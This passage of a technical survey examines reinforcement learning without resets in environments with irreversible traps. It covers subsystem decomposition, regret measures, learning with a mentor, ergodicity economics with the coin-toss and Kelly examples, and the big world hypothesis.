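The algorithm needs one piece of prior knowledge, the transition graph. This lists which states can follow each action in each state, but not how likely they are or what rewards they bring. From the graph, Yu and Heidt divide the environment into regions, using a method that Bather published in 1973:

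1. Find every region that the agent can never leave and within which it can get from any state to any other.
2. Set aside the states from which the agent is bound to end up in one of these regions, whatever it does.
3. Among the remaining states, remove every action that could lead out of them. Then search again in the same way, and repeat until no states are left.

Each resulting region is a communicating subsystem. Some actions are certain to keep the agent inside it, and the others are exits, each with some chance of leading to a region or state from an earlier round of the search. For the breakable robot, the first round finds the broken state. The second finds the working state, where safe work is the only action certain to keep the robot working and fast work is an exit.

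Because each subsystem is communicating, existing methods work inside it. Yu and Heidt run RVI Q-learning in each subsystem, using only actions that keep the agent inside it, to estimate the best average reward the agent can get there. For the robot, these averages are 1 in the working state and 0 in the broken one.

A second learner decides where the agent should settle. It treats each subsystem as a single state, where the agent can either stop and receive a one-time reward equal to the subsystem's estimated average reward, or take an exit. Exits give no reward. The expected total reward is therefore the average of these estimates, weighted by the agent's chance of settling in each subsystem, as in the formula for $g_\pi$. Since every exit can lead to an earlier level, no policy can keep exiting forever, and undiscounted Q-learning converges.

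For the working robot, the value of this stopping problem satisfies $v = \max(1,\, 0.99v)$, so $v = 1$ and the robot should stay. In Pitis's cliff example, an agent can jump down to a lower path but never climb back up. Suppose the agent earns 5 per step on the high path, nothing on the middle path and 10 on the low path. The low path is worth 10, and so are the middle and high paths, because the agent can jump down from them. The agent should therefore jump twice, even though it earns nothing on the middle path. If the second jump kills the agent 60% of the time, the middle path is worth only 4, and the agent should stay on the high path.

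Finally, the algorithm combines these decisions into one policy. In a subsystem where the agent should stay, it follows the best policy found there. In the others, it leaves through the chosen exit. The learners run at the same time, so the second uses estimates that are still improving.

Yu and Heidt prove that, with probability 1, the estimated gains converge to $g^*(s)$ for every state. They also prove that after some finite time, every policy the algorithm produces has the best possible gain from every state, but the algorithm does not indicate when that time has been reached.

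The algorithm was tested on 100 randomly generated environments with 20 to 147 states each. In 77 of them, the best achievable gain (long-run average reward) depended on the starting state. Each run had 750,000 iterations, and the learned policies achieved the best gain from about 96% of the states on average.

The agent sometimes collected very low rewards before it settled. In one environment, they totaled about −1,380 on average. The agent had taken the quickest route to its exits, through states with rewards between −5 and −8 per step, although other routes gave as much as 10 per step. Two extended versions of the algorithm also account for these rewards. They came close to the best possible totals in almost all the environments but achieved the best gain from somewhat fewer states.

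### Where the data come from

Like earlier proofs for RVI Q-learning, this one requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state, including the exits. A robot that always works fast survives about 100 steps on average, so one robot can't provide these data. In their experiments, Yu and Heidt went through every action in every state in each iteration. With the same procedure, the breakable robot would try fast work 750,000 times and break about 7,500 times.

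Yu and Heidt acknowledge that a single run may not reach all the relevant parts of the environment, so they allow the data to come from a simulator or from one or more runs, possibly by several agents.

A simulator and a fleet of robots both bring resets back. The simulator does so directly, while in the fleet each broken robot stays broken but the learner carries on with one that works. When the episodic robot was replaced every 100 steps, the replacement was part of the objective, so the best policy wore the robot out. Here the resets affect only the data. The objective still gives a broken robot a value of 0 forever, so the final policy never works fast. An owner with a good simulator and a single real robot gets the right policy for that robot, but not a way for the robot to learn it in its own single life.

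The transition graph alone would help such a robot, because it shows that fast work can lead to a state with no way out. More generally, the graph shows which actions might be irreversible, so an agent can explore its current subsystem thoroughly without the risk of leaving it. Yu and Heidt describe the subsystems as safe to explore with existing methods, but this means only that the agent can't get stuck. It may still lose a lot of reward.

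But the graph doesn't show what the agent will find after an irreversible action. If the agent must choose between two identical doors that lock behind it, the graph is the same whichever room is the good one, so knowing the graph doesn't improve its odds of choosing that room.

Yu and Heidt hope to remove the need for the graph and suggest that an agent could learn it through persistent exploration. They note that in many simulations a designer can read the possible next states from the program's code. Outside a simulator, an agent that learns the graph by itself takes an irreversible action before it learns that the action is irreversible.

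### Three ways to count a loss

Whether a learner seems to cope with traps also depends on what its critics compare it with. One option is ordinary regret, which takes the best average achievable from the start as its standard:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(g^*(s_1) - R_t\big)$$

Another compares each reward with the best average achievable from the state the learner is in at the time:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(g^*(s_t) - R_t\big)$$

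The third comes from discounted theory and counts mistakes instead of adding up rewards. A step is a mistake if the learner's expected discounted reward from then on is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best possible from its current state. A learner meets the PAC-MDP criterion (for "probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes") if, with high probability, the number of mistakes stays below a limit that grows at most polynomially in the number of states and actions, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the inverse of the allowed failure probability. Sham Kakade introduced this way of counting in 2003.

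Suppose one robot works fast from the start and breaks after 100 steps. Another stands idle for 1,000 steps, earning nothing, and then works safely forever. Over a million steps, with $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\varepsilon = 10$ for the last row, their records are:

| | Breaks after 100 fast steps | Idle for 1,000 steps, then safe |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 200 | 999,000 |
| Loss compared with the best average from the start | 999,800 | 1,000 |
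| Loss compared with the best average from the current state | −100 | 1,000 |
| Steps counted as mistakes | 100 | 990 |

Only the loss from the start shows that the first robot did far worse than the one that was slow to begin. By the second measure, the first robot beat the benchmark, because it earned 1 more than the best long-run average on each of its 100 working steps, and after that no robot in its position could have earned anything. By the PAC-MDP count, it made about a tenth as many mistakes as the slow robot.

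The gap between the first two measures is the sum of $g^*(s_1) - g^*(s_t)$ over all steps. For the broken robot, this is a loss of 1 per step over 999,900 steps. A comparison with the current state omits this loss, because it lowers the standard as soon as the agent's prospects get worse.

This also explains why PAC-MDP guarantees can hold in every finite environment, regardless of which states the agent can return to. If an agent must choose between two doors that lock behind it, choosing the wrong one counts as at most one mistake. Inside the room, the agent has no choices left, so it is behaving as well as possible. Every learner therefore meets the PAC-MDP criterion in this example, although none can guarantee low regret from the start.

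Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this kind of comparison a less obvious form of the assumption that all errors are recoverable. In their version of the two doors, one leads to Heaven and the other to Hell. Once in Hell, the agent counts as successful under comparisons made on its own states. They find the same feature in some definitions of regret and in the related notion of asymptotic optimality.

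That criticism is right when the question is whether an agent is safe, because comparisons with the current state don't measure how careful the agent was before an accident. They are still useful for measuring how well it learns from wherever it happens to be, which is all one can ask after an accident it could not have foreseen. Deviation regret, which measures how much an agent would have gained by changing its policy in a fixed way, also evaluates the agent from the situations it actually reached.

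### Asking a mentor

Plaut and colleagues keep the strict comparison from the start and give the agent a mentor, such as a surgeon who oversees a surgical robot. The agent is never reset, and its environment may contain traps. Before each action, it can ask the mentor to show what they would do in the current state. The agent learns only from these answers and never observes its rewards.

Regret here is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start from the same state and each then faces the results of its own actions. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the regret grows at every step. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the number of questions to grow more slowly than the number of steps $T$. The agent then does almost as well as the mentor on average and needs help less and less often.

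In their setting there can be infinitely many states, so the agent may never see the same state twice. It has to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. Each state is a point in a space with $n$ dimensions, and Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. Write $\pi^m(s)$ for the mentor's action in state $s$. For any two states $s$ and $s'$,

$$\big\|P(s, \pi^m(s)) - P(s, \pi^m(s'))\big\|_{TV} \le L\,\|s - s'\|$$

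The left side is the largest difference that the choice between the two actions can make to the probability of any set of next states. So if the agent in $s$ does what the mentor would do in $s'$, this difference is at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the states.

For example, suppose a robot's risk of breaking during fast work rises gradually with its temperature, and the mentor switches to safe work at 60 °C. A robot that still works fast at 60.1 °C, because the mentor did at 59.9 °C, runs only a slightly higher risk than the mentor would. If the risk jumped from zero to certainty at exactly 60 °C, the assumption would fail. Plaut and colleagues give a similar example, in which spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry about the same risk of cancer. They argue that if the risk did jump at 3 mm, a good description of the states should place the two spots far apart.

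At each step the agent does the following:

1. It predicts what the mentor would do, using a standard learning algorithm.
2. It looks through its stored answers for a state within a distance $\varepsilon$ in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If it finds one, it takes the predicted action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, does what the mentor does and stores the answer.

It also asks at random moments, about $k$ times in total, to keep improving its predictions.

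The proof first limits how much harm the agent's own mistakes can do. The agent can take a wrong action only if the mentor chose that action in a state at most $\varepsilon$ away, so each mistake changes the probabilities of what happens next by at most $L\varepsilon$. With $k$ random questions, the expected number of wrong predictions is at most about $T/k$, up to logarithms and constants that depend on the problem. The total change in probability is therefore about $L\varepsilon T/k$. Plaut and colleagues choose

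$$k = T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}, \qquad \varepsilon = T^{-\frac{1}{n+1}}$$

which makes the total shrink like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. The longer the agent's life, the smaller the chance that its own mistakes ever lead it into a trap that the mentor would have avoided.

The second part of the proof turns this into a limit on regret. Plaut and colleagues split regret into two parts. State-based regret measures how much worse the agent's states are than the mentor's, assuming the mentor's actions are taken in both. Action-based regret measures how much worse the agent's actions are than the mentor's in the agent's own states. If the mentor always works safely, the robot that breaks after 100 fast steps has a state-based regret of 999,900 and an action-based regret of −100, which add up to the 999,800 in the table. Comparing actions only in the agent's own states gives −100 and leaves out the state-based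 regret.

State-based regret is the dangerous part, because a single mistake can cost the agent all its later reward. But a life of $T$ steps has at most $T$ units of reward to lose, and the chance of losing them because of a mistake is only about $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Multiplying the two gives a regret of about

$$T \cdot T^{-\frac{1}{2n+2}} = T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

The number of questions has the same order. Both therefore grow more slowly than $T$, but Plaut and colleagues admit that for large $n$ the difference is slight. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the bounds come to:

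| Dimensions of a state | Bound as a share of a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^8$ |
| 2 | 10% | $10^{12}$ |
| 5 | 32% | $10^{24}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |

The number of questions grows quickly with the number of dimensions because the agent needs answers from all over the space of states it visits. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the theorem has little relevance to a real robot unless a much simpler description of its situation is enough.

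The proof also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. For some classes, the next state must also be random enough not to be concentrated on a few unusual cases. Finally, the agent must measure distances between states perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to perfectly detecting unfamiliar situations, which is still a major open problem, and they don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. The result is still important because it shows that an agent can learn in an unknown environment with traps, without resets and with less and less help, and do nearly as well as its mentor would from the same start.

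### Knowledge from outside the agent's life

With two identical doors, the agent needs to ask the mentor only once. The mentor goes left, the agent follows, and its regret is zero. The agent learns from the mentor which door is safe, which it couldn't have found out by exploring without risking an irreversible mistake.

The guarantee therefore depends on how good the mentor is. If the mentor goes through the wrong door, an agent that follows has no regret by this measure, however much less reward it gets than the best policy would. Plaut and colleagues describe an earlier result, by Kosoy in 2019, in which the agent can learn to approach the best possible reward even with a mediocre mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. That result covers only finitely many states and a finite list of possible environments. Another 2019 guarantee,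 by Maillard and colleagues, also assumes a finite number of states.

Other researchers give the agent prior knowledge. According to Plaut and colleagues, some assume that the agent knows exactly which actions cause a catastrophe. Others assume that it knows one completely safe policy, but they also reset it from time to time. Yu and Heidt use a weaker kind of prior knowledge, a transition graph that shows which steps might be irreversible but not whether they are bad. They learn the rest by letting agents fall into traps in a simulator or across a fleet, so that the final agent never has to.

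In each case, someone or something other than the agent has already identified the dangers. For a surgical robot or a self-driving car, this assumption is more realistic than recoverability, because people have long experience of what goes wrong in surgery and driving. It is less realistic for an agent in a situation that is new to everyone, where a mentor may also have to guess.

Plaut and colleagues also want agents to learn caution without a mentor, from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic. For example, someone who has had serious food poisoning may be more careful about food afterwards. Their current model doesn't include this kind of learning, which works only when dangers first appear in a milder form. The breakable robot gets no such warning, because all its fast steps go well until the last one.

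## Is an expected average the right measure for an agent that lives only once?

Average reward and discounted value are both expected values, so they average over every way the agent's life could go. The agent lives only one of those lives, and if the possible lives differ greatly, the average may not describe any of them. Ole Peters of the London Mathematical Laboratory and his collaborators argue that decision-makers should instead look at averages over time in a single life. Several researchers have brought this approach, called ergodicity economics, into reinforcement learning.

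### Two averages

Suppose many copies of an agent follow the same policy in separate copies of one environment. An observer can average the reward at one particular step across all the copies, or follow a single copy and average its rewards over an endless run. A reward process is ergodic if the two averages agree for every step $t$ and, with probability 1, in every life:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_t] = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k$$

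*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* gives this definition and a weaker one. A process is asymptotically ergodic if the left side only approaches the right side as $t$ grows, so the early part of a life may differ from the rest.

Markov chains can also be ergodic, but that property concerns states rather than rewards. Under a fixed policy, the sequence of states is a Markov chain, and it is ergodic if it can get from any state to any other and doesn't run in a fixed cycle. The paper proves two links between ergodic chains and ergodic rewards, for finitely many states and rewards that depend only on the latest action and transition. If the chain is ergodic and the agent's starting state follows the chain's long-run distribution, the rewards are ergodic. If the chain merely ends up in a single recurring set of states, without a fixed cycle, the rewards are asymptotically ergodic.

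Rewards can be ergodic even if the chain isn't. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, describe an agent that never leaves its starting state and earns 1 per step whichever state that is. Their example of the reverse, an ergodic chain with non-ergodic rewards, doesn't work. An agent moves at random between two states, earning 1 in one and −1 in the other, and they argue that the rewards aren't ergodic because the variance of the total grows without limit. But after $n$ steps the total is typically only about $\sqrt{n}$ away from zero, so the reward per step still settles at 0, as the later theorem implies.

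The two averages differ permanently when the same policy can settle in separate regions. The robot that slides down a chute into one of two rooms has a gain of 1.5, but in any single life it earns either 5 per step or nothing. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* describes a similar problem for a robot that may work in a small town or a big city, each with different risks. The policy that does best on average over both places may be wrong in each, so the paper recommends learning the best policy for the place where the robot is. That works only if the robot can find out where it is before it takes a risk it can't reverse.

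### The delivery robot

The same paper opens with a robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a crowd, and on 1% of trips someone in the crowd permanently breaks the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. A successful direct trip is worth 90 points, so the direct route has an expected value of $0.99 \times 90$, or about 89 points per trip, compared with 80 for the safe route. But a robot that always takes the direct route has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips.

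| Trips | Chance of surviving on the direct route | Expected total, direct | Expected total, safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 89 | 80 |
| 10 | 90% | 852 | 800 |
| 22 | 80% | 1,767 | 1,760 |
| 100 | 37% | 5,649 | 8,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 8,910 | 80,000 |

From the 23rd trip on, the safe route also has the higher expected total, so an expected value doesn't have to favor the direct route. The figure of 89 is misleading because it describes a trip that starts with a working robot. Using it for every trip assumes that each destroyed robot is replaced for free.

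Average reward needs no correction here, because it is already higher for the safe route (80 per trip) than for the direct one (0). *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* lists fatal states like this among the cases where ergodicity breaks. But the direct route leads to a single recurring state, "destroyed", so by the paper's own theorem its rewards are still asymptotically ergodic. The direct route's expected reward exceeds its long-run average only on the early trips.

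### The coin toss

The case against average reward uses a different example, which Baumann and colleagues adapted from Peters. An agent starts with wealth of 100. In each round, a fair coin raises its wealth by 50% or lowers it by 40%, and the reward is the change in wealth. Expected wealth grows by 5% per round, because $(1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05$. After two rounds, the four equally likely outcomes are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their mean is 110.25, but only one of them is above 100.

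Over many rounds, heads and tails come up about equally often, and each pair multiplies wealth by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$. Wealth in a typical life therefore shrinks by about 5% per round. After 1,000 rounds, the expected wealth is about $10^{23}$ and the median is about $10^{-21}$. Only about one life in 7,000 ends with more wealth than it started with. Nearly all of the expected value comes from lives with 686 or more heads, which together have a probability of less than one in $10^{30}$.

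The agent can do better by staking only a fraction $f$ of its wealth in each round. The expected growth factor is then $1 + 0.05f$, and the typical one is

$$\sqrt{(1+0.5f)(1-0.4f)} = \sqrt{1 + 0.1f - 0.2f^2}$$

This is highest at $f = 0.25$, a result known as the Kelly criterion after work by John Kelly in 1956.

| Share of wealth staked | Expected growth per round | Typical growth per round | Median wealth after 1,000 rounds |
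|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 1.25% | 0.62% | about 50,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 0 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 3.75% | −1.9% | 0.0000005 |
| 1 | 5% | −5.1% | about $10^{-21}$ |

Average reward fails because it takes the expectation over lives before it lets time go to infinity. After $n$ rounds, the expected reward per round is $100\,[(1+0.05f)^n - 1]/n$. This grows without limit for every positive stake $f$, and at every $n$ it is highest for an agent that stakes everything. The theorems about ergodic chains don't apply, because if the state leaves out wealth, the reward depends on the agent's history, and if the state includes wealth, there are infinitely many states and no long-run distribution.

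Averaging the same rewards over time in one life doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that loses nearly all of its 100 has an average reward of 0 over an endless life, and so does one that never bets. Any stake between zero and a half gives an infinite average. Singling out the quarter stake requires averaging the change in the logarithm of wealth instead of the change in wealth.

An agent can be ruined in this game without falling into a trap. If its wealth has fallen to 1 and it keeps staking everything, it has less than a 10% chance of ever getting back to 100. If it switches to staking a quarter of its wealth, it is certain to recover eventually, after about 750 rounds on average, so the ruin comes from the policy and a better policy can reverse it. This assumes that money is infinitely divisible. If wealth below one cent counts as nothing, being broke is a trap, and an agent that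 stakes everything typically falls into it within about 175 rounds.

### Changing what the agent averages

If the reward is the change in the logarithm of wealth, a fixed stake produces rewards with the same distribution in every round. The two averages then agree, and maximizing average reward leads to the quarter stake. Baumann and colleagues tested this with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. After 100,000 training episodes, they ran each learned policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds, starting from 100:

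| Reward during training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm of wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in a transformation learned from data | 17,517 | 956,884 |

When Baumann and colleagues ran the first policy a million times, its mean rose to about 48,000, because the larger sample included some of the rare lucky runs. In the smaller sample, the policy looks worse even by its own standard, the mean.

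The third row matters because a designer often doesn't know how rewards depend on past rewards. The method records one run and estimates $v(u)$, the variance of the next change when the total is $u$. It then calculates

$$h(x) = \int^x \frac{1}{\sqrt{v(u)}}\,du$$

and trains the agent on changes in $h$, which vary by about the same amount at every level. In the coin toss, the size of a change is proportional to wealth, so $v(u)$ is proportional to $u^2$ and $h$ is a multiple of the logarithm.

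Baumann and colleagues also tested the method on two standard tasks, with five runs each, changing the equipment after training. When balancing a longer pole, the method did slightly better than the ordinary algorithm. In a task where an arm has to reach a point, only the agent with the transformation still succeeded after they lengthened one of the arm's links. These tests measure how well a policy copes with a changed machine, not how well it does over one long life.

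Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, keep the usual objective and add a second term. The agent maximizes

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big] + \lambda\, G$$

where $G$ is the long-run growth rate and $\lambda$ sets its weight. They estimate $G$ by adding up the rewards over a window of $N$ steps and taking the $N$th root, with the sign of the sum. In a simulated moon landing with $N = 2$ and in pole balancing with $N = 5$, most values of $\lambda$ gave a higher median reward than the same algorithm without the extra term. It isn't clear that growth explains the improvement. With $N = 2$, a sum of 100 counts as 10, so the term mainly reduces the weight of large rewards. Sheng and Baumann also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out traps.

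A third approach keeps the rewards unchanged but has the agent face the same choice many times within one training episode, while its wealth compounds. Suppose a safe action leaves wealth unchanged, and a risky one multiplies it by 0.6 with probability $p$ and by 1.5 otherwise. An agent that maximizes expected wealth takes the risk when $p$ is below 56%, while one that maximizes growth takes it only when $p$ is below 44%. According to *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, agents trained on single rounds switch to the safe action at 56%, and those trained on repeated rounds switch close to 44%. Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, extend this work from tabular methods to neural networks.

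However, repeating the risky action doesn't change whether it raises expected wealth. Over $k$ rounds, wealth grows by an expected factor of $(1.5 - 0.9p)^k$, which is above 1 for the same values of $p$ as in a single round. The agent becomes more cautious because its training almost never includes the extremely lucky runs that dominate this expectation, so with enough data it should become reckless again.

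*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* acknowledges that all three remedies have worked only in fairly simple environments. The experiments also let the agent train over many lives to prepare for a single one. The PPO agent that learned to protect its wealth had trained on 100,000 games, each starting again with a wealth of 100.

### Is growth the right goal?

Economists' standard way to handle the coin toss is expected utility theory, which doesn't need time averages. A person assigns a utility to each outcome and chooses the gamble with the highest expected utility. If the utility of final wealth $w$ is $\log w$, the best stake is a quarter. A common family of utility functions is $w^{1-\rho}/(1-\rho)$, where a higher $\rho$ means a stronger aversion to risk and $\rho = 1$ stands for the logarithm. The best stake is about an eighth for $\rho = 2$ and a half for $\rho = 0.5$, however many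 rounds remain.

*'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) compares the two approaches for an investor who divides money between a risky and a safe asset. Maximizing growth gives a share of $(\mu - r)/\sigma^2$ for the risky asset, where $\mu - r$ is its expected extra return and $\sigma$ its volatility. Maximizing expected utility gives that share divided by $\rho$, the investor's relative risk aversion, as Robert Merton showed in 1969. If the extra return is 5% and the volatility 20%, an investor who maximizes growth borrows money to put 125% of their wealth into the risky asset, while an investor with $\rho = 5$ puts in 25%. The mathematics does not make the cautious investor's choice a mistake. Toda also cites a 1974 objection by Merton and Paul Samuelson to the idea that the logarithm could replace every other utility function over a long enough horizon.

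Peters and Alexander Adamou take the opposite view in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018). They treat a utility function as a description of how wealth changes over time, not as a matter of personality. In their account, the right function is linear if gains add up and logarithmic if they multiply, and anyone who uses a different one ends up with less. DRCMR (2025), a Danish research center, summarizes a further argument by Peters and Oliver Hulme under the title "Expected-utility maximizers don't maximize utility". For example, the agent with $\rho = 0.5$ has utility proportional to the square root of its wealth. If it stakes half its wealth each round, its expected utility grows by 0.6% per round, but its typical wealth and typical utility don't grow.

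Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility can be a sensible guide even if nobody receives it. It can rank gambles for one person making a single choice, and it needs no assumption about averages over people or time. They also give a case in which the average growth rate is a poor guide. A person with $10,000 faces three rounds. Under plan A, each round divides wealth by 1,000 for certain. Under plan B, each round multiplies wealth by 10, except for a one-in-10,000 chance that it multiplies wealth by $10^{-200{,}000}$. Plan A has the higher average growth rate, but it leaves the person with less than a cent, while plan B has a more than 99.9% chance of leaving them with $10 million.

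Every real agent has a finite life, and the growth rate doesn't indicate how long that life must be for the rate to be a reliable guide. A defender of growth could call the example unfair, since three rounds are far too few for plan B's rare disaster to show up. But even in the coin toss, an agent that stakes a quarter of its wealth each round is below its starting wealth in about 31% of lives after 100 rounds and in 4% after 1,000.

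In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2023), Matthew Ford and John Kay describe the approach as old-fashioned growth maximization "with a new metaphysical justification" and argue that no general theory of decisions under uncertainty can leave out psychology. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues answer in *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"* (2023) that Ford and Kay are wrong to think the theory applies only where no measurable uncertainty is left. They add that the theory makes different predictions from expected utility theory in laboratory experiments.

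The experiments test whether people take fewer risks when gains and losses multiply than when they add up. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) found that they do, but tested only 18 participants. Doctor and colleagues, who discussed an earlier version of the study, objected that it applied expected utility to each round separately, although participants received only a final payment. They also suggested that multiplying gambles are harder to judge, which could by itself make people more cautious.

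In *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 58 participants and a preregistered plan. Participants could see their current wealth throughout, and it was updated after each choice. The growth theory predicts a risk aversion of 0 in the adding session and 1 in the multiplying one, while the rival model predicts the same value in both. The results strongly favored the growth theory. This weakens Toda's criticism that the approach has produced few testable predictions. The results are weaker evidence against expected utility theory as a whole, because the rival model assumed that people apply one fixed utility function to every round. Payment still depended on final wealth, so part of the earlier objection remains.

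How people behave also doesn't settle what a designer should want from a machine. Baumann and colleagues argue that the growth perspective suits machines well because it doesn't depend on psychology, but someone still has to decide how much a rare, very good life should count against many ordinary ones. As the number of rounds grows, an agent that stakes a quarter is almost certain to end up richer than one that stakes a half. A designer can still prefer the half stake without making an arithmetic error, by giving more weight to the rare lives in which it wins by an enormous margin. Maximizing growth is therefore also a preference, and the designer has to justify it.

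This choice can't be avoided when a single step is irreversible. Suppose the robot above the chute could stay where it is and earn a certain 1.4 per step forever. The chute has the higher expected average reward, 1.5, although the robot earns nothing afterward in 70% of lives. A time average can't rank the two options in advance, because the chute's time average will be either 5 or 0, depending on where the robot lands. Expected utility can rank them, but the ranking depends on the utility function. If the designer uses the square root of the robot's lifetime average, staying has an expected utility of 1.18 and the chute 0.67. With the logarithm, the robot would refuse the chute however good the better room was and however small the chance of landing in the other one, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

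## Why might an agent in a world much larger than itself never finish learning?

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton dispute the expectation in most learning theory that an agent's estimates will converge and that it will then follow one good policy for the rest of its life. Their 2024 paper, *The Big World Hypothesis and Its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent has to rely on approximations. According to a summary by Amii, a Canadian research institute, Javed made a stronger claim in an earlier talk, that even with infinite data such an agent couldn't represent the best policy because it has no room for it.

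### More computing power

Javed and Sutton argue that the hypothesis holds even as computers improve. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton reasons that the world contains many other agents, and what goes on in their minds matters. If every agent becomes ten times larger, the world each one faces grows too.

The opposing view is that many decision problems have simple solutions, and a large enough network can find one and keep it. The best evidence is how much large networks do with fixed parameters. In the interview, Sonya Huang of Sequoia also points to self-driving cars trained mostly in simulation. Javed replies that engineers had to keep correcting the simulator whenever it differed from real driving, and Sutton adds that a car will still meet something unexpected on the road.

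The two sides disagree mainly about the size of a good policy, and less about the size of the world. Go has about $10^{170}$ legal positions, far more than any machine could store, yet a program can master it and stop learning. A thermostat's policy needs only a few bits, however complicated the weather is. The hypothesis matters only if good behavior requires more information than the agent can hold.

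Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, turn this into a criterion for test environments. They measure an agent's capacity $c$ by how much information about the past it can retain, and call an environment $k$-complex if the smallest achievable prediction error shrinks like $1/c^k$. For $k = 1$, ten times the capacity cuts the error to a tenth, but no finite agent gets it to zero. In existing benchmarks for continual learning, by contrast, the error soon becomes so small that extra capacity hardly helps. Language models improve steadily with size, which looks more like the pattern in $k$-complex environments. That supports the big world hypothesis, although it also means that fixed networks keep improving as they get larger.

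Limited capacity alone doesn't force an agent to keep learning. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* notes that if everything in the agent's history is equally informative about the future, the agent gains nothing by replacing old information with new, so it can leave a full memory as it is. Endless learning helps when recent experience predicts the future better than older experience does.

### Tracking

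An agent tracks when it keeps adjusting its answer to its current surroundings. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that predicts electricity prices in a world with two seasons. Suppose the price averages 10 during the 100 days of summer and 20 during the 100 days of winter, with random daily variation (standard deviation 3). An agent that knows the season and can store two numbers learns both averages and then has nothing left to learn.

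A smaller agent can store only one number, $U$. Its best fixed prediction is 15, which is off by 5 in both seasons. Alternatively, it can move its prediction toward each day's price $Y$ by a fraction $\alpha$, the step size:

$$U \leftarrow U + \alpha\,(Y - U)$$

A large step size lets the agent catch up quickly after a change of season, but it also makes the agent chase the random daily variation. The table gives the average squared error per day, leaving out the part that nobody could predict:

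| Step size | Error from lagging behind the season | Error from chasing daily variation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always predicts 15) | 25.0 | 0 | 25.0 |
| 0.02 | 19.3 | 0.1 | 19.4 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 1 (predicts yesterday's price) | 1.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |

The best step size is about 0.28. All the tracking agents in the table do better than the best fixed answer, even though the world repeats the same two seasons forever. Sutton, Anna Koop and David Silver argued in 2007 that tracking can help even in a world that doesn't change, if the agent encounters the world's parts one at a time.

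Many convergence proofs require step sizes that shrink toward zero. In this example, an agent that averages all past prices with equal weight would settle at 15 and lose the benefit of tracking. Abel and colleagues ran a similar comparison in a grid world with 10 versions, each with its own walls and rewards. At every step, the world had a 0.1% chance of switching to another version, and the agent couldn't see which one it was in. Over 250 runs, Q-learning with a constant step size of 0.1 earned more reward than Q-learning with a shrinking one, a result they call unsurprising.

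Tracking also changes which kinds of forgetting count as failures. Researchers often test continual learners on old tasks and call poor results "catastrophic forgetting". Kumar and colleagues object that forgetting a task does no harm if the task never returns. Even a task that does return may not be worth remembering if the agent can relearn it quickly.

### Large worlds and traps

A tracking agent corrects its mistakes after making them. In the price example, it is off by almost 10 on the first day of nearly every season. Suppose there is no daily variation, but any error above 8 bankrupts the agent for good. An agent that always predicts 15 is never off by more than 5, so it survives. Every tracking agent in the table goes bankrupt on the first day of winter if it starts at 15 in summer. The argument for endless adaptation therefore assumes that the agent survives the errors it learns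 from.

The size of the world doesn't guarantee this, nor does it rule it out:

| | Every mistake is recoverable | A trap exists |
|---|---|---|
| Small world | Two rooms with an open door | A corridor with two doors that lock behind the robot, one to a good room and one to a bad room |
| Vast world | A warehouse with a billion rooms, all with open doors | The same warehouse with one pit |

The corridor has only three states, and the robot that can break for good has two. In the open warehouse, a robot could spend its whole life without seeing most of the rooms, but it could always return to where it had been.

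An agent in a vast world rarely sees exactly the same situation twice. A camera with only 1,000 black or white pixels can produce about $10^{301}$ different images. UCRL2, which needs to try each action many times in each state, would learn almost nothing if it treated every image as a separate state. The agent therefore has to judge an action by what happened in similar situations. For a dangerous action, that requires an assumption about similarity like the one Plaut and colleagues needed for their agent with a mentor.

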